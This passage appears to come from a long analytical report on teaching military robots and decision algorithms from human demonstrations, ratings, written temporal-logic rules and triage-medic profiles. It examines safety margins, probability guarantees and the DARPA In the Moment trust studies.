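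A takeover shows at least one thing the person wouldn't accept. If the sergeant grabs the controls as the robot turns towards a schoolyard, she has ruled out something it was about to do. Such a limit is closer in form to many rules of engagement, which forbid particular actions and leave the rest open. But APPL's takeover version makes little use of this limit, because it fits settings to what the person did after taking over and ignores what the robot was doing before. It would learn from the schoolyard takeover how fast the sergeant drove away and how much room she left, but none of its eight settings could represent that the schoolyard is off limits. It also fits settings the same way whether the person took over to prevent a crash or to save a few seconds.

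A rating shows approval or disapproval but not the reason for it. "Bad" near the schoolyard could mean the robot was too close, too fast or going the wrong way. Counting silence as approval makes the ratings even less informative. If the sergeant looks up to watch the ridge for 20 seconds, the software records 40 approvals of whatever the robot did.

An operator could combine the three methods by taking over to mark the limit, driving to show the alternative, and rating the robot to check whether it applies the lesson in the right places. Xiao and colleagues tried a similar sequence over four courses. The robot first trained in simulation. One user then demonstrated on the second course, another took over on the third, and another gave ratings on the fourth, which cut the average time there from 88.8 to 76.4 seconds. The researchers then combined the lessons into a single policy through further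 training in simulation.

That last step makes it much harder for a military unit to remove one user's lesson, because the policy now combines several. As long as each lesson has its own settings, someone can delete the settings for an order that has ended.

In almost all these experiments, the teacher wanted the robot to reach its goal quickly without hitting anything. Engineers can write that purpose as a reward, and a robot may then not need a human teacher. Xiao and colleagues trained one version of APPL entirely by trial and error in simulation. It averaged 34 seconds on a physical course, compared with 43 for a version that had learned from a human drive on the same course. Human teaching should help more when the purpose is hard to write down, as a captain's often is, but the project didn't test a purpose like that. The teachers in the physical experiments were researchers who set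 their own goals, so they had no separate commander whose intent they could misunderstand. The Army said in 2020 that it planned outdoor tests with soldiers as drivers.

### Does the planner's safety carry over?

Xiao and colleagues say that APPL inherits safety and explainability from the planner it tunes. A policy that steers the robot directly could learn to drive into a wall. APPL's learning software can only change the planner's settings, and every command still comes from the planner, which predicts where the robot will go and takes obstacles into account.

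The claim about explainability is largely right for the versions that store a few sets of settings. An officer can read in a table that a takeover changed the safety margin, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. The claim about safety is weaker, because the software changes some of the settings meant to keep the robot safe.

In an invented example, the sergeant's robot is 0.50 metres wide and comes to a gap of 0.80 metres between two collapsed walls. Its planner, simplified here, rejects any path that comes closer to an obstacle than a set margin, which is 0.30 metres by default. The robot needs 0.50 + 2 × 0.30 = 1.10 metres, so it stops. The sergeant drives it through slowly, with 0.15 metres to spare on each side. The planner would reject her path at any margin above 0.15 metres, so the software lowers the margin to 0.10 metres. The robot now needs only 0.70 metres and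 gets through the gap by itself.

A week later, people are queuing for water in a lane, leaving 0.80 metres between the queue and a wall. A flat laser scan of this space looks much like a scan of the earlier gap, so the software loads the same settings. The robot drives past 0.15 metres from the people, where the default settings would have made it stop.

On the Jackal, each command could run for up to 0.25 seconds, enough time for a person stepping sideways at one metre per second to cover 0.25 metres. A margin of 0.30 metres leaves time for a new command before the person reaches the robot, although the robot still has to brake. With a clearance of 0.15 metres, the person could reach the robot before a new command is issued. The sergeant's drive was safe because the walls couldn't move, but the software had no record of that reason.

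Real demonstrations can shrink the margin even more. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, one takeover cut it from 0.30 metres to 0.02. It also roughly halved the maximum speed, to 0.26 metres per second, which partly compensates for the smaller margin. The margin can also grow, as it did in the narrow corridor of the first maze, where it rose to 0.40 metres. The software looks for the combination of eight settings that best reproduces the driver's commands, and it treats the margin like the other seven.

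*APPLV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to APPL with some Army funding, tests the safety claim more directly. It used a vision-language model to choose the settings for four conventional planners. The training data came from an expert's rules and from earlier learned policies, so no operator taught it in the field. On physical courses with two of the planners, the robot finished all six runs using APPLV's settings. Using settings from the expert's rules, it finished three with one planner and two with the other.

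The simulated results are less reassuring. With a planner called TEB, which adjusts a whole timed path at once, the robot collided in 0.78% of 900 runs (about 7) after the model had learned from examples. The researchers then trained the model further by trial and error, and the collision rate rose to 8.90% (about 80 runs), even though this training penalized collisions. The share of successful runs hardly changed because the robot ran out of time far less often. Its average time fell from 17.6 to 12.5 seconds.

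The same extra training reduced collisions for two of the other planners, so further learning doesn't always make a robot less safe. But with the TEB planner in place throughout, the collision rate rose more than tenfold when the settings changed. So a planner's safety record with one set of settings is weak evidence of how safe it will be after an operator teaches it new ones.

### Limits on what an operator can teach

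Engineers can put fixed bounds on each setting so that no lesson can push it too far, but the bounds are only useful if they also apply to everything the robot has already learned. One version of the rating method limited the margin to between 0.10 and 0.60 metres. But the physical robot in the same study used the older sets of settings from takeovers, and one of those had a margin of 0.02 metres.

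In the invented example, a minimum of 0.30 metres would protect the people in the queue but stop the robot from using the gap. A minimum of 0.10 metres would let the robot use the gap but also let it pass closer to the people. Choosing between them means deciding how much risk to accept, and a sergeant who urgently needs to get through the gap is probably the wrong person to decide. A commander or safety engineer could set the minimum in advance, and a separate runtime constraint could enforce it.

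In *SRL-MPC* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a learned policy adjusts the distance that a planner tries to keep between a robot and its neighbours, but only within bounds of 0.2 and 1.0 metres and by at most 0.1 metres per step. In simulated crowds of 25 robots, all the robots reached their goals without a collision in 92% of trials, compared with 68% when the settings were fixed.

Even so, robots collided in 3 of 20 trials with six real robots. The bounds apply to the distance the planner aims for, and the robot may end up closer. The planner can also trade this distance off against its other goals, though it heavily penalises falling short. It also needs accurate positions for the robot's neighbours. In simulations with 15 robots, typical position errors of 10 centimetres raised the share of trials with collisions from 1% to 60%.

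A better rule for the sergeant's robot would set two minimum distances, perhaps 0.10 metres for walls and one metre for people. The robot would then have to recognise people and drive differently around them. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, tested whether robots adapt to obstacles in this way by swapping one obstacle for another on the same route in simulated kitchens. Their score is 1 if a robot is always most careful around people and animals, less careful around fragile objects and least careful around sturdy ones such as bins. A score of 0 means the robot's care has no consistent relation to the obstacle.

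When asked only for suitable distances and speeds, one model gave answers that scored 0.98. When it had to write the whole driving program, the robot's actual movements scored 0.38. One reason was that the program set a lower speed for a zone around each obstacle, but the robot's path never entered the zone, so the robot never slowed down. Choosing the distance first and then sizing the zone to fit raised the score to 0.58.

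Vision-language-action models did worse. They had a collision in between 42% and 59% of the runs in which they reached the goal, and telling one of them to be very careful around a named obstacle didn't help. Until robots can reliably give people more room than walls, it seems safer to keep the larger margin everywhere and have a soldier drive the robot through narrow gaps.

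## The river crossing: adding written rules to demonstrations

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (2020) describes how a soldier might teach a robot something new just before a mission. The robot already follows a procedure for crossing danger areas, places where a moving unit is exposed, but it has never crossed a river with its current load. During rehearsal, the soldier finds a river in a friendly area and drives the fully loaded robot across by remote control. The soldier repeats this until the system can give assurance that it has learned to cross safely and still follows the danger-area procedure. The robot then crosses the river by itself during the mission.

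Unlike in the earlier cases, the robot learns from both a soldier's driving and a procedure that someone else wrote. It can therefore learn a commander's requirement even if the soldier never demonstrates it.

The July 2020 announcement marked the start of a three-year project with the University of Texas at Austin. Army researcher Craig Lennon said learning new behaviours after fielding would be "a significant step forward" in how the Army trains and approves autonomous systems. He also thought it could let robots learn in operational environments "without coming home again to be checked".

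The announcement acknowledges a difficulty with this aim by citing the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the US Defense Department. The board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, which accompanied its 2019 recommendations, warns that for systems that learn over their lifetime, "challenges remain for continual certification" that they do not learn behaviours outside their intended use. The board's *AI Principles* state that the department should test AI systems across their whole life cycle, within a well-defined domain of use. But the board also thought that for a system that keeps learning, this domain can be very hard to define and traditional tests are not enough. Some of the checking would have to happen on the system itself while it runs, which might also complicate weapons reviews.

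Aviation has the same problem. *Static vs. Dynamic*, a newsletter article on certifying AI, quotes the US aviation regulator as suggesting that learning systems may need "recurrent certification".

### Writing the river rule

The Texas project addressed this by giving the learning software a written rule along with the demonstrations. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe et al., 2021) sets out the method, and *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis et al., 2023) develops it further. Lennon co-wrote both papers.

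The rule is in temporal logic. It starts from statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "water" (the robot is in the water) and "clear" (the far bank is free of enemies). A few symbols combine them:

- ¬p means that p is false.
- p ∨ q means that p or q is true.
- G p means that p is true from now on.
- p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, and that q does become true at some point.

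The Army's announcement doesn't spell out the danger-area procedure, so take an invented rule: stay out of the water until the far bank is clear. The obvious way to write it is

¬water U clear

This contains a trap. Suppose an enemy patrol stays on the far bank all night and the robot waits on the near bank, as it should. The robot has broken the formula, because "clear" never became true. If the bank stays occupied on one night in five, no policy can satisfy the formula with a probability above 0.8, however well the robot behaves. A better version is

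(¬water U clear) ∨ G ¬water

In words, the robot either stays out of the water until the far bank is clear or stays out altogether.

A similar gap appears in Djeumou and colleagues' ground-vehicle experiment, which used the rule "¬gravel U goal". They explain that the rule does not necessarily require the robot to reach the goal, only to avoid gravel if it does. But under the standard definition of "until" (U), which their own formulas for "always" and "eventually" rely on, the robot must reach the goal. This probably made little difference in the experiment, because the demonstrations also led to the goal. Still, the mistake is easy to make, and a soldier with no training in logic would be unlikely to catch it.

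### How the software learns under a rule

The software models the world as a set of states, such as "on the near bank" or "in the water". The robot receives only indirect observations of the state, such as a camera label that is sometimes wrong. Engineers call this kind of model a partially observable Markov decision process, the POMDP in the paper's title.

Partial observation matters for teaching because the soldier often has more information than the robot. She may wait on the bank because she can see a patrol upstream that is out of range of the robot's sensors, so the recording shows no cause for her wait.

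The method uses four symbols:

- σ is the policy, which gives the probability of each action for each observation.
- θ is the set of weights in the reward function.
- φ is the written rule.
- λ is the probability with which the rule must hold.

The software looks for a σ and a θ that meet three conditions. The robot's expected total reward should equal the average total from the soldier's drives. The policy should have as much causal entropy as possible, which adapts the Husky's method to a robot that has to act without knowing how uncertain events will turn out. The last condition is the new one:

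Pr_σ(φ) ≥ λ

Here Pr_σ(φ) is the probability that the robot satisfies the rule when it follows policy σ. To calculate it, the software includes progress on the rule in each state, so that "near bank, far side not yet clear" and "near bank, far side clear" become separate states. It can then add up the chances of reaching a state from which the rule is certain to hold.

Finding the best policy for a given reward is the hard part. The number of times the robot takes an action in some state is the number of times it is in that state multiplied by the probability that it chooses the action there. Both numbers are unknown and both change with the policy. Multiplying unknowns together makes large problems very slow to solve.

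The software therefore replaces each product with a linear approximation around its current policy. Suppose the robot currently spends 10 time steps on the near bank and waits with probability 0.5, which gives 5 waits. A new policy might raise these to 12 steps and 0.6. The true number of waits is then 12 × 0.6 = 7.2, and the approximation gives

10 × 0.6 + (12 − 10) × 0.5 = 7.0

That is close enough. But if the new policy raises them to 20 steps and 0.9, the true number is 18 and the approximation gives only 14. The approximation works for small changes, so the software moves in small steps and checks each one:

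1. It solves the approximate problem, without letting the probability of any action change by more than a set factor.
2. It takes the resulting policy and calculates exactly where that policy would lead the robot in the model, and how likely the robot would be to satisfy the rule.
3. If the exact score is at least as good as before, it keeps the new policy and allows larger changes next time. Otherwise it goes back to the old policy and allows only smaller ones.

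It repeats these steps until the permitted change becomes tiny. Then it adjusts the reward weights to bring the robot's totals closer to the soldier's, as the Husky's software did, and starts again.

The paper calls the exact calculation a verification step. The calculation checks the policy against the software's model of the river but doesn't test whether that model matches a real river.

The policy can also miss the required probability. If λ is 0.95 and a policy achieves only 0.93, the software subtracts a penalty proportional to the shortfall from its score. A heavy penalty makes a shortfall unlikely when a compliant policy is easy to find, but the software returns the best policy it has found, even if that policy falls short. The search can also stop at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall, so a shortfall doesn't prove that the rule is impossible to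 meet. The software already calculates the probability, so a fielded version could display it and refuse to release a robot that falls short.

### Tests on grids and in a simulated village

Djeumou and colleagues first tried the method on small grid-based problems, with ten demonstrations for each. In Avoid, the robot has to reach an exit while two players patrol routes that it doesn't know. This is roughly the captain's order to supply the post without giving away its position. The rule required a probability above 0.98 that the robot would stay undetected until it reached the exit. The software could not learn the task from the demonstrations alone, but it learned an optimal policy when given the rule as well. Unlike the Husky's software, it had a feature for being detected.

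Another test used a 14-cell maze in which the robot could sense only the walls next to it. The rule was to stay out of two bad cells with a probability of at least 0.9. When the teacher could see the whole maze, policies learned without the rule or any memory of past observations scored 57% lower than when the teacher had only a partial view. Adding memory reduced the drop to 18%. With the rule, the teacher's extra information made almost no difference to the scores.

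The researchers also tried the maze rule with no demonstrations. The robot mostly stayed where it was, which kept it out of bad cells. When they added a penalty for time, it left the maze by the best possible route. Prohibitions alone give a robot no reason to move, so a demonstration or a written reward has to supply one.

The rule made no difference to performance in a problem where the robot had to intercept another player. The researchers suggest this was because the reward features could already express what the rule required.

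The experiment closest to the Army's plan used a simulated Clearpath Warthog in a village built with the Unity game engine. A person drove it to a waypoint ten times. The driver preferred road to grass and grass to gravel, but often drove on gravel anyway. The rule required at least a 0.9 probability that the robot would stay off gravel until it reached the goal. The robot could see only four grid cells in each direction, and its terrain labels were right 90% of the time.

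With the rule, the robot reached a target without touching gravel, although it started from different places than the driver had. Without the rule, it drove on gravel. The researchers report a 294% difference in total reward. (Their sentence credits the larger gain to the learner without the rule, but the rest of the text makes clear that the learner with the rule did better.)

That figure overstates what the rule contributed. The researchers calculated it with their own reward function, which gave −30 for gravel and −2 for grass, so a robot ordered to avoid gravel was bound to score well. The more useful result is that a single line of logic corrected a bad habit found throughout the demonstrations.

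The village model had 3,350 states and 944 possible observations. The table compares how long the software and SARSOP, an established planner for such problems, took to find a policy for a fixed reward in some of the grid problems. The time limit was one hour on a desktop computer.

| Problem | States | Djeumou and colleagues | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 17 | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |
| Intercept, with slipping | 1,321 | 13 s | 81 s |
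| Avoid, small grid | 2,241 | 35 s | 9 s |
| Avoid, large grid | 19,797 | 58 min | no policy within the limit |
| Evade, large grid | 36,361 | 60 min | no policy within the limit |

On small problems SARSOP often found slightly better policies, but it could not handle the largest ones. Tens of thousands of states is an advance over most earlier methods of this kind, which managed only tens, but it is still small for a river crossing. A grid of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 positions, and recording whether the far bank is clear doubles that to 20,000 states. Adding the robot's heading, the depth of the water or the position of a patrol would increase the number further. Learning also requires solving the problem again each time the weights change, although each search starts from the last policy.

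The Army expected to move its tests to a physical Warthog by mid-2022. The 2023 paper reports only simulated driving, and there seems to be no published test of the method on a real vehicle.

### What a 95% guarantee covers

Suppose the software reports that the robot will follow the river rule with a probability of 0.95. This applies to one crossing. If the robot makes ten crossings and the outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten comply is

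0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So there is about a 40% chance of at least one breach. At 0.9, the threshold in the village experiment, the chance that all ten crossings comply falls to 0.35. For a 0.95 chance that all ten comply, the robot would need about 0.995 on each crossing.

Real failures may not be independent. If fog causes most of them, they will cluster on foggy nights. The robot might then have a better chance of ten clean crossings, but when it fails, it is more likely to fail several times in a row.

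The number is also accurate only if the model and the labels are. In an invented example, the enemy occupies the far bank on one crossing in five, and the robot uses its camera to decide whether the bank is clear. The model assumes that the camera misses an occupied bank 10% of the time, so it predicts that the robot will enter the water too early on 2% of crossings and comply on 98%. If fog raises the actual miss rate to 40%, the robot complies on only 92% of crossings. The software would still report 98%, because its model still assumes a 10% miss rate.

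Djeumou and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by its assumption that engineers already know how the robot's actions change its state and how reliable its observations are. The engineers knew both in the simulated village. In the Army's scenario, the soldier has to teach the robot because it has never crossed a river with this load, so nobody is likely to have good figures for how it would move through the water. Lennon also suggested demonstrations for a damaged robot whose old behaviours no longer work, and damage would make an existing model wrong too.

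The published method therefore differs from the Army's description, in which repeated demonstrations lead to assurance. More drives give the software better information about what the soldier prefers, but they don't make the calculated probability more trustworthy, because it comes from a model that the drives don't change. Demonstrations could in principle improve the model, for instance by showing how far the current pushes the robot, but Djeumou and colleagues leave learning without a known model to future work. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses the related question of when a robot has had enough demonstrations.

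Without the model, a tester who only counted crossings would need 59 compliant ones in a row to be 95% confident that the robot complies at least 95% of the time. The robot would have to make them by itself, since the soldier's driving shows only what the soldier can do. Fifty-nine crossings are far too many for a rehearsal, and the result would apply only to that river in those conditions.

The river on the mission may be terrain the robot never met in training. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, open with a robot that learned on grass, dirt and road and then comes to water. If no training drive contains water, the kind of learning the Husky used leaves the weight for water at whatever value it had before training. They tested a similar case on a simulated Warthog, using training drives without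 mud and then three routes with it. The usual method left mud with a weight of zero and gave grass a negative weight, so the robot preferred mud. It spent 31%, 17% and 90% of the three routes in mud.

Their alternative considers 64 possible sets of weights and works out how likely each is, given the drives. Terrain that the drives give little information about gets a low reward. The robot then spent 21% of the first route in mud and avoided it completely on the other two. Telling the software in advance which terrain to prefer cut that share to 6%. On one route, the cautious robot travelled about 60% further than the other to avoid the mud.

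This kind of caution would suit a robot facing an unfamiliar river, but it only works if the robot can recognise what is unfamiliar. Ellis and colleagues gave the robot perfect terrain labels from the simulator. A robot using a real camera might label shallow brown water as dirt, and would then have no reason to be careful. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes the general point that some safety problems appear only when a system operates in the real world.

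### Who writes the rule, and what if the soldier breaks it?

The researchers wrote every rule and chose every threshold in the experiments. In the field, the soldier knows the river, an officer has authority over the procedure, and the person who can write temporal logic is probably an engineer hundreds of miles away.

A sensible way to divide the work would be to prepare a library of rules before deployment. Officers would say what each procedure requires, engineers would write and test the formulas, and the soldier would only mark on a map which bank is which. This should work for a danger-area procedure, which changes slowly, but less well for an order that lasts one night. Rules on the use of force raise further problems because their terms depend so much on judgement.

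A commander should choose λ, as with the minimum safety margin, and not leave it to a software default. A λ of 0.95 means accepting a breach on one crossing in twenty, even if the model is perfect.

The soldier's driving may break the rule, as the driver's did in the village. There the software put the rule first and produced a robot that stayed off gravel even though its teacher had driven on it. That seems right when the teacher was careless or took a shortcut. But suppose a scout radios the sergeant that the far bank is clear, and she drives into the river before the robot has any record of this. She followed the procedure, but the recording doesn't include the scout's report. If the software overrides her demonstration without alerting anyone, it will produce a robot that obeys the rule, but nobody will find out that the robot has no way to receive the scout's report.

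Checking a recorded drive against a written rule is easy, so the software could stop at the moment of the breach and ask her about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses targeted questions to learn about features that a teacher ignored, and a similar approach might work for rule breaches. If she made a mistake, she can delete the drive and repeat it. If the scout's report was missing, she can add it. If she thinks the rule itself is wrong, perhaps because the river was rising and waiting would have meant losing the robot, the question should go to whoever has authority over the rule. The robot should follow the existing rule until that person answers.

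There is also a technical reason not to leave rule-breaking drives in the data. The software adjusts the weights until the robot's totals match the teacher's. Suppose the teacher averaged 20 metres of gravel per drive and the rule keeps the robot at zero. After each round the robot is still 20 metres short, so the software makes gravel more attractive, and the rule again keeps the robot off it. If this continues, the learned reward can favour gravel even though the rule forbids it. The robot stays off gravel while the rule is in force, but if a new order lifts the rule and the unit keeps the old reward, the robot may take detours to drive on gravel.

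## When expert teachers disagree: DARPA's In the Moment programme

Two experienced military leaders facing the same situation may decide differently, and often there is no single right answer. DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, gave this as the reason for In the Moment, a programme to build and test algorithms for such decisions (*Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, 2022). It chose to start with battlefield triage, where a medic short of time, blood or help decides whom to treat first. It planned to spend 24 months on small units and 18 months on mass-casualty events.

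Matt Turek, who managed the programme, said that building one fixed attitude to risk into the software would not work for the military, partly because "commander's intent changes from scenario to scenario". DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) reports that the research teams began work in 2023. The second phase began in April 2025 and added cybersecurity, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the companies building the algorithms.

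These decision-support algorithms choose between options in simulated emergencies, and no soldier taught them by driving a robot. But a robot that stays with a unit for months will probably have several teachers, and most of the methods described so far assume that every demonstration serves the same purpose.

Engineers usually test an algorithm by comparing its answers with correct ones. Turek borrowed an alternative from medical imaging, where radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places. If the algorithm's line falls within the spread of the experts' lines, the algorithm counts as comparable to a human. The analogy is imperfect because an organ has a real edge, even if it is hard to see, whereas two medics can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whom to treat.

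### From a medic's choices to a profile

The programme's method has five steps:

1. Researchers define decision-maker attributes, which are tendencies that might explain why experts choose differently.
2. A person works through scenarios that force a choice between priorities.
3. The choices give a profile of that person on each attribute.
4. Engineers steer an algorithm towards the profile.
5. A score measures how closely the algorithm's choices match the person's.

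In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) concentrated on two attributes. The first is how much priority a medic gives to saving as many lives as possible. A medic who scores high on it may treat several moderately injured people before one who is severely wounded. The second is how much priority a medic gives to patients who are expected to function well after treatment.

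The researchers recorded each attribute as a probability distribution, because a medic who usually tries to save the most people won't do so every time. They estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per person per scenario. They asked fewer and smoothed the answers into a curve, which makes the comparison easier but adds no information about the medic.

To compare a person's distribution P with an algorithm's distribution Q, they used a standard measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

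JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and D(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all possible answers. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If, in 80% of cases, a medic takes the option that saves the most lives, an algorithm that does so in 50% of cases diverges from her by 0.07, and one that does so in 20% diverges by 0.28.

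A good score of this kind can hide disagreement. If the medic and the algorithm each depart from their usual priority in two cases out of ten, their distributions match perfectly. But if they depart from it in different cases, they disagree about four of the ten.

### Steering a language model

An early experiment showed that written descriptions could steer some language models. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios for *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who behaved well. In one scenario, an ambulance crew has just loaded a wounded man when they learn that he is an armed robber. The clerk he shot is inside the shop in equally serious condition, and the ambulance has room for only one patient.

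The researchers told the model what an attribute meant and whether to act as someone high or low in it. They also tried a voting scheme in which they asked the model to answer five times as someone high in the attribute and five times as someone low in it. If the target was high, each "high" answer counted as a vote for the option the model chose, and each "low" answer counted as a vote against the option it chose. The table gives the share of answers that matched the target for the most and least successful models.

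| Model | Target | No steering | Description | Description and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | High | 49.4% | 79.6% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Low | 50.6% | 76.1% | 86.4% |
| Falcon 7B | High | 60.6% | 58.3% | 46.5% |
| Falcon 7B | Low | 39.4% | 38.6% | 48.9% |

These models are small and old by current standards, so the exact figures matter less than what they measure. An answer counted as correct if it matched a label chosen by the scenario's author and reviewed by at least one other researcher. The experiment did not compare the models with real medics.

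The labels can also be harder to interpret than they look. In another scenario, six casualties arrive at a field hospital. The medic and an inexperienced colleague can treat all six together, which gives each a moderate chance of survival. Or the medic can treat three herself, which gives them a high chance, and leave the other three to the colleague, which gives them a low chance. Hu and colleagues label splitting the casualties as the risk-averse choice.

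Suppose each of the six casualties has a 50% chance of survival if the medic treats everyone, while splitting them gives three a 90% chance and the other three a 10% chance. If each casualty's outcome is independent of the others, both plans save three people on average. The chance that at most one survives is 11% if the medic treats everyone and 2% if she splits them, so splitting is the more cautious plan for the total number saved. But a medic who most fears leaving anyone with little hope would call it the riskier plan. Llama 2 chose the split when steered towards risk aversion, but its explanation was that treating all six together would probably lower overall survival, a claim that isn't in the scenario.

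Kitware later changed the method so that the language model only rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and simple arithmetic, instead of the model, picks the option closest to the target. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes this approach, with targets between 0 and 1. If the target for saving the most lives is 0.9 and two options score 0.8 and 0.2, the software picks the first. It can reuse the same ratings for any target, so switching to another person's profile requires no retraining.

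### Do people delegate to an algorithm that decides as they do?

DARPA wanted to know whether a close match makes people more willing to delegate a decision. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as this willingness. In the planned test, triage professionals would see decisions made by a steered algorithm, an unsteered one and a human, without knowing which was which, and would say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

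In an early trial by Cohn and colleagues with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, the alignment score did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. For the next study, the researchers added estimates of injury severity to make the trade-offs clearer, and showed participants the options that the algorithm had rejected. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation for saving lives, but the results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent. When the researchers recalculated that study's scores with a new method based on how a larger group had answered, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. This is encouraging, but they developed the method after seeing the weak result, so it needs a test on new participants.

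*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant. The researchers suggest that explanations help most when people already agree with the algorithm, but their test found no significant interaction between agreement and explanation. They measured trust but did not ask participants to delegate decisions.

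The strongest published evidence comes from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's evaluation team. They analysed results from 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. The participants' profiles covered attributes such as how much they favour patients from their own unit and how much weight they give to personal safety. When participants had to choose between an algorithm steered towards their own profile and an unsteered one, they chose the steered one 85% of the time. Kitware gives 85% as the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60% in the first.

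That is a large preference, but a forced choice between two algorithms doesn't show that a medic would give the decision to either. The correlation between alignment and trust ratings was also modest, at 0.23, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article on triage, reached the conclusion stated in its title.

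People don't always prefer an algorithm that copies them. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes a lottery experiment in which most people were happy to delegate to an algorithm that maximised their expected winnings. Noticeably fewer delegated to one that tried to choose as they had before. The difference may arise because lotteries have a widely accepted measure of success and triage often doesn't. If so, a close match between algorithm and person should matter less for tasks such as finding the fastest safe route.

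British medics took part in a further trial in October 2025, described in Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. They reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI system. The system had been set either to share the medics' priorities or to differ from them. Langford's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that the analysis was still under way. DARPA's current programme page, *In the Moment*, gives no results, and there seems to be no public final evaluation.

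### When two teachers want opposite things

In a hypothetical example, a robot carries four units of blood to three casualties. One is badly wounded and needs all four units to have a good chance of surviving. The other two need two units each. Ortiz, a medic, has taught the robot in exercises to help the worst wounded first. Bell, another medic, has taught it to save as many people as possible.

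| | Badly wounded casualty (needs 4) | Second casualty (needs 2) | Third casualty (needs 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bell | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Behaviour cloning can produce the bottom row. If the software minimises the sum of squared differences from the two teachers' choices, it gives the badly wounded casualty the amount x that minimises (x − 4)² + (x − 0)², which is 2. Neither medic would have made that choice, because it leaves every casualty without enough blood.

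Averaging the medics' profiles has a similar problem. Suppose Ortiz scores 0 on saving the most lives and Bell scores 1, so their average is 0.5. If the options include the useless split, which scores 0.5, the nearest-option method picks it. If the options are only the medics' own choices, both are equally far from the target. *Steerable Pluralism* leaves such ties out of its accuracy figures, but a robot carrying the blood would still have to decide what to do.

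Averaging makes sense when teachers want the same thing and differ only by accident. If Ortiz drives a track at 1.1 metres per second and Bell at 1.3, a speed of 1.2 will probably suit both.

A better approach for conflicting priorities is to label each demonstration with its teacher's name and learn a separate profile for each person. The robot then gives the blood as Ortiz would or as Bell would. This takes more data, because if each operator must answer 30 to 50 questions, ten operators must answer 300 to 500. The unit also needs a way to choose a profile. If the robot uses the profile of whoever is on duty, the badly wounded casualty's chances depend on the shift. A vote among the profiles would be more consistent, but it would favour whichever view more of the unit's teachers held.

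The commander could instead take medical advice and select a profile before the mission, then change it when the order changes. This seems the best of the three options for a military unit, because someone with authority over the mission makes the choice and the software can record it. The commander could also set a target for each attribute directly, without copying any one person.

But the captain can only choose from what the teachers and researchers have supplied. She may want to hold back two units for a patrol due at dawn, but neither medic's profile includes that preference, and an attribute for saving the most lives doesn't cover it either. The Husky had the same problem with lines of sight, because its features didn't include them. The published trust experiments steered algorithms towards individual people or chosen targets, but did not test these three approaches on a robot with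 conflicting teachers.

### A close match to the wrong judgement

With separate profiles, an investigator can find out whose judgement the software followed, which might be impossible with a policy cloned from everyone's unlabelled demonstrations. But a perfect match to Bell shows only that the software makes the same choices as Bell.

*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The unsteered model treats the thief first because of his injuries. When steered towards moral desert, it treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

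In war, the same reasoning could put a lightly wounded comrade ahead of a badly wounded prisoner. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. An algorithm that copied a medic who strongly favours their own unit could therefore score very highly on alignment by breaking the law. This preference is worth measuring, since real medics may have it and a unit should know. But it should not become a setting that can override medical urgency.

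Cohn and colleagues warn that a strong preference for quality of life could lead the software to give patients with severe disabilities lower priority, and they say that personal profiles should complement standard doctrine without overriding it. They also list rules of engagement among the areas where their method could apply. That seems a much worse fit, because rules of engagement exist partly to hold soldiers with different temperaments to the same limits.

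A profile also doesn't show what the commander wants. Cohn and colleagues treat attributes as traits that stay stable across situations, but Turek's original point was that commander's intent changes. Bell's wish to save the most people may fit one order but conflict with a later one.

Shared priorities are not enough for safe delegation either. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that the person delegating must also trust the system's beliefs. An algorithm with exactly the same priorities as Bell could still send the blood to the wrong casualty if it misjudged who was bleeding most.

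The programme's attributes also leave out the patient's wishes, since they describe the medic. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) write in *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* that good clinical practice takes each patient's values into account when handling ethical conflicts. An unconscious casualty can't express those values, but the attributes leave them out even when the casualty is conscious.

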